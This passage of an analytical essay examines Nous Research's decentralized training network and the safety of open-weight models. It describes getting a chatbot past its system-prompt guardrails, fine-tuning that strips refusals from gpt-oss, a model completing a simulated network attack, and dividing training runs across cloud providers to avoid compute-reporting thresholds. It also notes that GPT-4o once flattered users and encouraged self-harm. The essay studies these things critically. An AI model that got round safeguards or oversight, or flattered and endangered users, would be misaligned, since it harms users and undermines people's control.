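Psyche also improves on the original method by letting clients start the next step while the last results are still being sent. Clients can also send only the sign of each selected component, which shrinks the results by a further factor of more than three.

Checking that a participant did the work honestly is harder than checking that its result arrived. Nous's approach is to have a second client repeat some of the work and compare the answers. But rounding can make two machines give slightly different answers even when both do the work correctly. If the comparison is too strict, it will reject honest participants, and if it is too loose, an attacker could gradually influence the model. In its description of Psyche, Nous Research called a practical solution "still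 an open problem".

Nous therefore began with a list of approved providers and promised open admission later. The early network was distributed but only partly decentralized, because Nous decided who could take part.

The first large model on Psyche was Consilience, with 40 billion parameters. Nous planned to train it on 20 trillion tokens. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) lists the version it tested at 1.2 trillion tokens, or 6% of the plan. That version scored 24.2% on MMLU, a knowledge test with four options per question, where random guessing would give about 25%. INTELLECT-1, an earlier distributed model a quarter of its size, beat it on all seven tests.

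The result doesn't support the idea that Psyche was already producing competitive models, but it doesn't show that DisTrO failed either. Nous chose broad training data over data that raises test scores, and left out the usual final stage of training on higher-quality text. Without the same model trained conventionally on the same data, nobody can separate the effect of DisTrO from the effect of those choices.

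Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* presents the run as proof that training at this scale was possible, and announces a move "from provability to performance". The company then turned to small experiments on training data. The last Consilience update on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, was in August 2025, followed by a series of 4-billion-parameter test models.

Nous also used Psyche to fine-tune Hermes 4.3, which is based on Seed-OSS-36B, a model by the Chinese company ByteDance. Nous trained Hermes 4.3 twice, once conventionally and once on Psyche with 24 nodes in data centres, which provides the most useful comparison so far. According to Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3*, the Psyche version did better on a set of tests, and its training ran about as fast because the nodes exchanged data while they were calculating. Nous published both models, so outsiders can check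 the result.

This one pair of runs is good evidence that fine-tuning on Psyche works, but it can't show that Psyche produces better models in general. It is weaker evidence about pre-training, the stage DisTrO was supposed to open up to smaller groups, because ByteDance had already pre-trained the base model for Hermes 4.3, as Meta had for Hermes 3.

### Where decentralized training stands in 2026

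Other groups have since come closer to what Franzen described. The computation figures in the table are estimates, based on the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Who could contribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Approved participants |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved participants |
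| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 processors |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | Anyone, mostly with consumer processors |

Covenant-72B was the largest decentralized pre-training run when Lidin and colleagues described it in March 2026. As in DeMo, the machines exchanged only the largest components and saved the rest for later, but they did so only once every 30 steps. They spent about 70 seconds communicating for every 20 minutes of calculation. To let strangers take part, the network checked whether samples of their contributions improved the model, and paid participants for useful work.

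The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, slightly above the 65.6% of Meta's Llama 2 70B, but Llama 2 did better on five of the other six tests. That is impressive for a model trained over the internet by a changing group of at least 70 participants. However, Llama 2 came out in 2023, and eight B200 GPUs are far beyond a hobbyist's budget.

Pluralis-8B is closer to the hobbyist prediction. *Agora* (2026) reports that 330 contributors' machines, most with consumer processors, trained it over 40 days alongside a few of the organisers' machines. Its prediction error stayed close to that of a conventional run. Pluralis specialises in splitting a model between machines, which avoids the memory problem that DisTrO leaves unsolved. So Franzen was right that hobbyists could help pre-train a model with billions of parameters, but they did it with a different method and at a small scale by current standards.

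Decentralized training is still far behind the largest companies. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the biggest decentralized runs had used about a thousandth of the computation behind models such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B falls within the range Epoch AI gave for those earlier runs, so it did not close the gap, and the leading companies have released stronger models since.

Epoch AI found that decentralized training was growing about 20-fold a year, against fivefold for the largest models. If both rates continued, decentralized runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI thought the communication problem was probably solvable, but it expected no catch-up this decade because the networks would have to attract so much hardware. A network with the peak computing power of Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, could train a model on the scale of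 GPT-4 in about 100 days. Matching the largest models would take an investment closer to the one behind Bitcoin.

That qualifies Franzen's larger prediction that distributed training could shift power away from big technology companies. Those companies can use similar methods to link their own data centres. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a single 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. DeMo's designers also had a small number of data centres in mind, and the companies with the most data centres may gain the most from it.

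## What safety questions arise, and how did his articles handle them?

Franzen did his most direct safety reporting by trying a Nous product himself. In November 2024 Nous opened a chatbot website, Nous Chat, which ran the 70-billion-parameter version of Hermes 3. Franzen asked it about making an illegal drug, and it declined.

### The warnings in Nous Chat

Franzen emailed Nous to ask why a company that promised unrestricted models had given its chatbot guardrails. Shivani Mitra replied that the site ran Hermes 3 "in its full form" and that the cautions came from the model's system prompt. She called them "common sense warnings rather than hard-stop rails". Franzen reported in VentureBeat that he tried again and got past the guardrails, as other people already had.

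Mitra's description was accurate. A system prompt makes some replies more likely and others less likely, but so does everything the user types afterwards. Nous had also removed refusals from Hermes 3's training data, so the model's training did little to reinforce the prompt. Steerability probably made the problem worse, since a model that readily follows instructions will also follow the user's.

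OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how the company trained two open-weights models to obey the system prompt when a user's message conflicts with it. Both still did worse at this than o4-mini, one of OpenAI's commercial models. OpenAI warned that system prompts might therefore give developers less protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals.

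Because Nous ran the website, it had stronger options. It could have filtered the answers separately or suspended users who kept asking for dangerous ones. Either would have fitted its view that guardrails belong in the application. Mitra mentioned only the system prompt, and Franzen did not report asking her about anything else.

His brief test shows that the warnings could fail, but not how often. The chatbot's answers may also have been wrong, since Franzen noticed in the same session that it sometimes seemed to invent web links. He ended by calling Nous Chat "certainly interesting and worth playing around with" and did not return to the guardrails. His readers choose software for companies and would have benefited from knowing that a business offering Hermes to customers needs its own filter.

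### Undoing OpenAI's safety training

Someone who downloads a model can also change its weights. Less than two weeks after OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, the researcher Jack Morris published gpt-oss-20b-base, a version without most of the original's safety training. It answered requests that the original would refuse. VentureBeat (2025) covered this version in August 2025, but it is unclear whether Franzen wrote the article.

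Some of OpenAI's training survived, and the new model sometimes still behaved like a polite chatbot when a prompt looked like a conversation with an assistant. Morris also said he had recovered only something close to the earlier model's behaviour, not the weights OpenAI had before its safety training.

Franzen weighs the benefits and risks in one sentence of the article, calling the change "valuable to researchers studying memorization, bias, or the impact of alignment" but adding that it brings "higher safety risks". The change does have research value. Morris found that the model could reproduce three of the six book excerpts he tried, which helps show what a model has memorised. But Franzen doesn't explain how large the risks are or who might face them. He describes the reaction as mostly "warm and elated" and quotes an admiring computer scientist, but no safety researcher.

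It also omits the most relevant evidence. OpenAI had expected people to retrain its models, and on the day it released them, it published the results of retraining them itself.

### What OpenAI found when it retrained its own model

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the test in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They imagined a skilled attacker who had millions of dollars to spend on computing but could not build such a model from scratch. They first trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to stop refusing requests, which was easy. Its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

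OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. The retrained model stayed below that level, and below the equivalent level for hacking. It scored one point higher than o3, an OpenAI model also below "High", on one internal biology test and lower on the others. It did well on written questions but was worse than human experts at finding faults in laboratory procedures.

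A model that almost never refuses may still be unable to cause a catastrophe, so a test of refusals such as Nous's RefusalBench can't measure how dangerous a model is.

The outside checks are important because OpenAI was assessing a product it wanted to release. The evaluation group METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang reviewed the method. OpenAI says it acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 they marked as most urgent. In SecureBio's own automated tests, the retrained model did about as well as o3 on average.

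### Added risk

Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with open models that anyone could already download. A new release adds little risk if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. On most of the biology tests, another open model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. The researchers had not retrained the competing models, so the real difference was probably even smaller.

This is a sensible way to judge one release, but it works less well for a series of them. Two of the three competing models came out while OpenAI was still testing. Each developer can truthfully say its model adds little to what others have published, even as the capability available to everyone keeps rising.

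Hermes adds a different kind of risk. Nous starts with models that other companies have published, so it contributes little new capability in biology or hacking. It removes refusals, which a skilled attacker could do without help. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that many users lack the skill or the motive to remove safeguards themselves. Hermes gives them a model with the refusals already removed. The extra harm is therefore likely to come from less skilled people and to involve things that need no exceptional ability, such as the fake bank message to an elderly neighbour.

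Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards, so withdrawing any one Hermes model would probably make little difference.

Some misuse of open weights is already common. Casper and colleagues note that modified open image models have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse, but warns against treating this as evidence of safety. That absence is some evidence about the models released so far, but much weaker evidence about more capable ones.

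### Stronger open models in 2026

Open models have improved a lot since OpenAI's test, especially at hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared open and closed models on 70 short security tasks and on longer simulated attacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the best open models four to seven months behind the closed ones. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025.

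One of the simulations is an attack on a company network with about 20 machines. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In July 2026 the institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, used it to test Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) gave these averages:

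| Model | Average step reached, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, the best open model at hacking in June 2026 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 |
| The most capable American models | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole attack on a simulated network in one of its ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. That is worrying, but the network was undefended and the model started with access to it. In a separate test of exploiting browser flaws, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, whereas the leading models did in about half the cases.

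The gap between open and closed models gives defenders time to use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards. AISI estimates that they now have less time to do this. It tested only cybersecurity, though, so we can't infer from its results whether open models are catching up as quickly in biology.

### Safeguards that survive retraining

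Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals because the model still has the knowledge it was trained to withhold. Developers can try to keep that knowledge out by filtering dangerous material from the pre-training text. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls this filtering the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release.

The best result comes from biology. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that models trained on filtered text kept their general abilities and resisted hostile fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens. That is a substantial attack, given that Nous used about 390 million tokens for all of Hermes 3.

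OpenAI had less success. It roughly halved the amount of some biological material in the training data for gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict. The two results are compatible, because a model can still learn plenty from half the material. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can work when developers remove whole scientific or technical fields, but that the details matter. Filtering doesn't seem to work for general tendencies, such as refusing harmful requests. One filtering method needed less than 1% of the computation used to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents.

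Hacking is harder to filter because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. In October 2026 Moonshot tried filtering on Kimi K3.1 Pro, saying it did not want to release open weights that would extend the frontier of hacking ability. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the filtered model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own hacking test, against 90.5% for a similar version without the precautions. The filtered model still outperformed its predecessor, Kimi K3, so filtering slowed the increase in capability but did not reverse it. The scores don't show how much capability an attacker could restore by fine-tuning.

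Filtering would suit Nous's approach better than refusals do. Users could discuss any subject with a version of Hermes built on a filtered model, and it could still lack the most dangerous knowledge. But the company that pre-trains the model has to do the filtering, and for most Hermes models that company is not Nous.

Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, including filters, so the realistic aim is to make this expensive. Developers also haven't agreed on when a model is too dangerous to publish. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that nobody had set risk thresholds specifically for open-weight models, and it takes its own from a framework for frontier models in general.

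### Nous's case that openness is safer

Nous answers these worries in *Open Source AI Ethics*, apparently written before the American election of November 2024. Nous argues that there is "no such thing as closed source, only degrees of openness". It calls safety through secrecy "security theatre" because secrets get out when employees change jobs or hackers break in. It adds that dangerous information is already available through search engines and books, and that outsiders can study a model's weaknesses properly only if they have its weights.

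The point about research is the strongest. AISI needs access to model weights for some of its safety work, and Casper and colleagues say the release of DeepSeek's R1 made independent research on a near-frontier model possible.

The point about leaks is weaker. Nous lists leaks from three AI companies, but only one was of a model, which came from the French company Mistral. In the other two, someone broke into OpenAI's internal messages and Anthropic's data leaked. Weights do leak, and developers should guard against this. But a closed model may never leak, or may leak only after defenders have had time to prepare, and a thief may keep the copy private. Publishing the weights is certain to make them available to everyone at once.

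Releasing a model's weights also can't be reversed. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month, by Casper and colleagues' count. Leaked weights are just as hard to recover, which is a reason to protect them rather than publish them.

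Nous also compares open models with Linux, the open-source operating system, and says Linux developers fix security flaws faster than private companies do. Linux users want those fixes because the flaws put their own computers at risk. But a swindler wants an unsafe model to stay unsafe, and publishing a safer version doesn't stop him from using the copy he already has.

The argument about search engines and books was more convincing in 2024. Information alone doesn't make someone a capable attacker, and OpenAI's retrained model fell short of experts on practical laboratory problems. But Kimi K3 carried out a simulated attack from start to finish, which no book can do. The comparison should now be with the other programs an attacker could use, and AISI's results suggest that those are improving quickly too.

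### Who can see a dispersed training run?

Franzen presented training over the internet as a way to shift power away from large technology companies. It could also weaken governments' control over dangerous models, but neither of his articles on training raises the question of oversight.

Regulators often use training computation as a rough guide to a model's capability. The EU AI Act requires developers to evaluate the safety of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 sets transparency and incident-reporting duties for developers who use more than 10²⁶. *The Closing Window* (2026) explains that such thresholds work only if advanced models need large clusters of processors that authorities can monitor, and if models below the threshold are not dangerous.

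The 15-billion-parameter model that Franzen covered in December 2024 was nowhere near the European threshold. No token count for Nous's run has turned up, but the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token gives a range:

| Training tokens | Estimated operations | Share of the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion, as for INTELLECT-1 | 9 × 10²² | 0.9% |
| 14.8 trillion, as for DeepSeek V3 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 13% |
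| 111 trillion | 1 × 10²⁵ | 100% |

Nous would have needed more than seven times as much text as DeepSeek used for V3. Nous also streamed the run live, so it was not secret.

Spreading a larger run over many sites wouldn't exempt it from the European threshold, which applies to total computation, but it could make a violation harder to find. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes how a developer could divide a run among several cloud companies so that none of them sees enough computation to report. Methods that need little communication make this easier. The machines training INTELLECT-1, for example, synchronised only once every 38 minutes, which leaves little regular traffic for an investigator to notice.

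Kryś and colleagues also worry about how to stop a training run. A government that discovers a dangerous model in a company's data centre can order the company to shut it down. In a fully decentralized network, strangers' machines would coordinate directly with one another, so no one could carry out such an order. No fully decentralized training network existed when they wrote in 2025.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) models whether a determined and well-funded developer could evade the rules. Rahman, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies the risks of advanced AI, concluded that dispersed runs could cross every existing or proposed threshold, but would cost more than using a single data centre. Rahman thinks the extra cost makes them unattractive to developers for now. The general finding is plausible, but the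 model extrapolates to far larger runs from experiments with no more than 16 billion parameters.

The most promising remedies focus on hardware. Dispersed training is less efficient, so it needs more processors. Rahman recommends registers of who owns them, limits on the memory of unregistered clusters, and protection and rewards for whistleblowers. *The Closing Window* also suggests asking internet providers to look for suspicious transfers, but acknowledges that a competent developer might disguise them. Rahman thinks this monitoring would probably fail.

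There are good reasons to think the largest runs will stay visible anyway. Frontier data centres use too much electricity and land to hide, and Epoch AI expects the leading companies to keep building them because they are more efficient. Kryś and colleagues also expect export controls on chips to keep working, since dispersed training needs at least as many processors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), however, calls the assumption that clusters are visible "increasingly fragile" and warns that it could erode within a decade.

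These views conflict less than they seem to, because dispersed networks can reach a fixed threshold long before they catch up with the leading companies. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the European limit. If decentralized runs kept growing 20-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI estimated for the period since 2020, one would cross the limit about a year after Covenant-72B, in early 2027. That date may be too early, since Covenant-72B was not much larger than the runs before it. But the 100-day run that Epoch AI imagined on a network the size of Folding@home would use about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twice the limit.

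For now, developers can get a capable model with few restrictions using far less computing if they start from open weights. Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to pre-train the largest Llama 3.1, well above the European threshold. By the same rule, one pass through Nous's fine-tuning data for the largest Hermes 3 took about 9.5 × 10²⁰, or one forty-thousandth as many. Meta trained Llama in huge data centres that any government could have found, and then published the weights.
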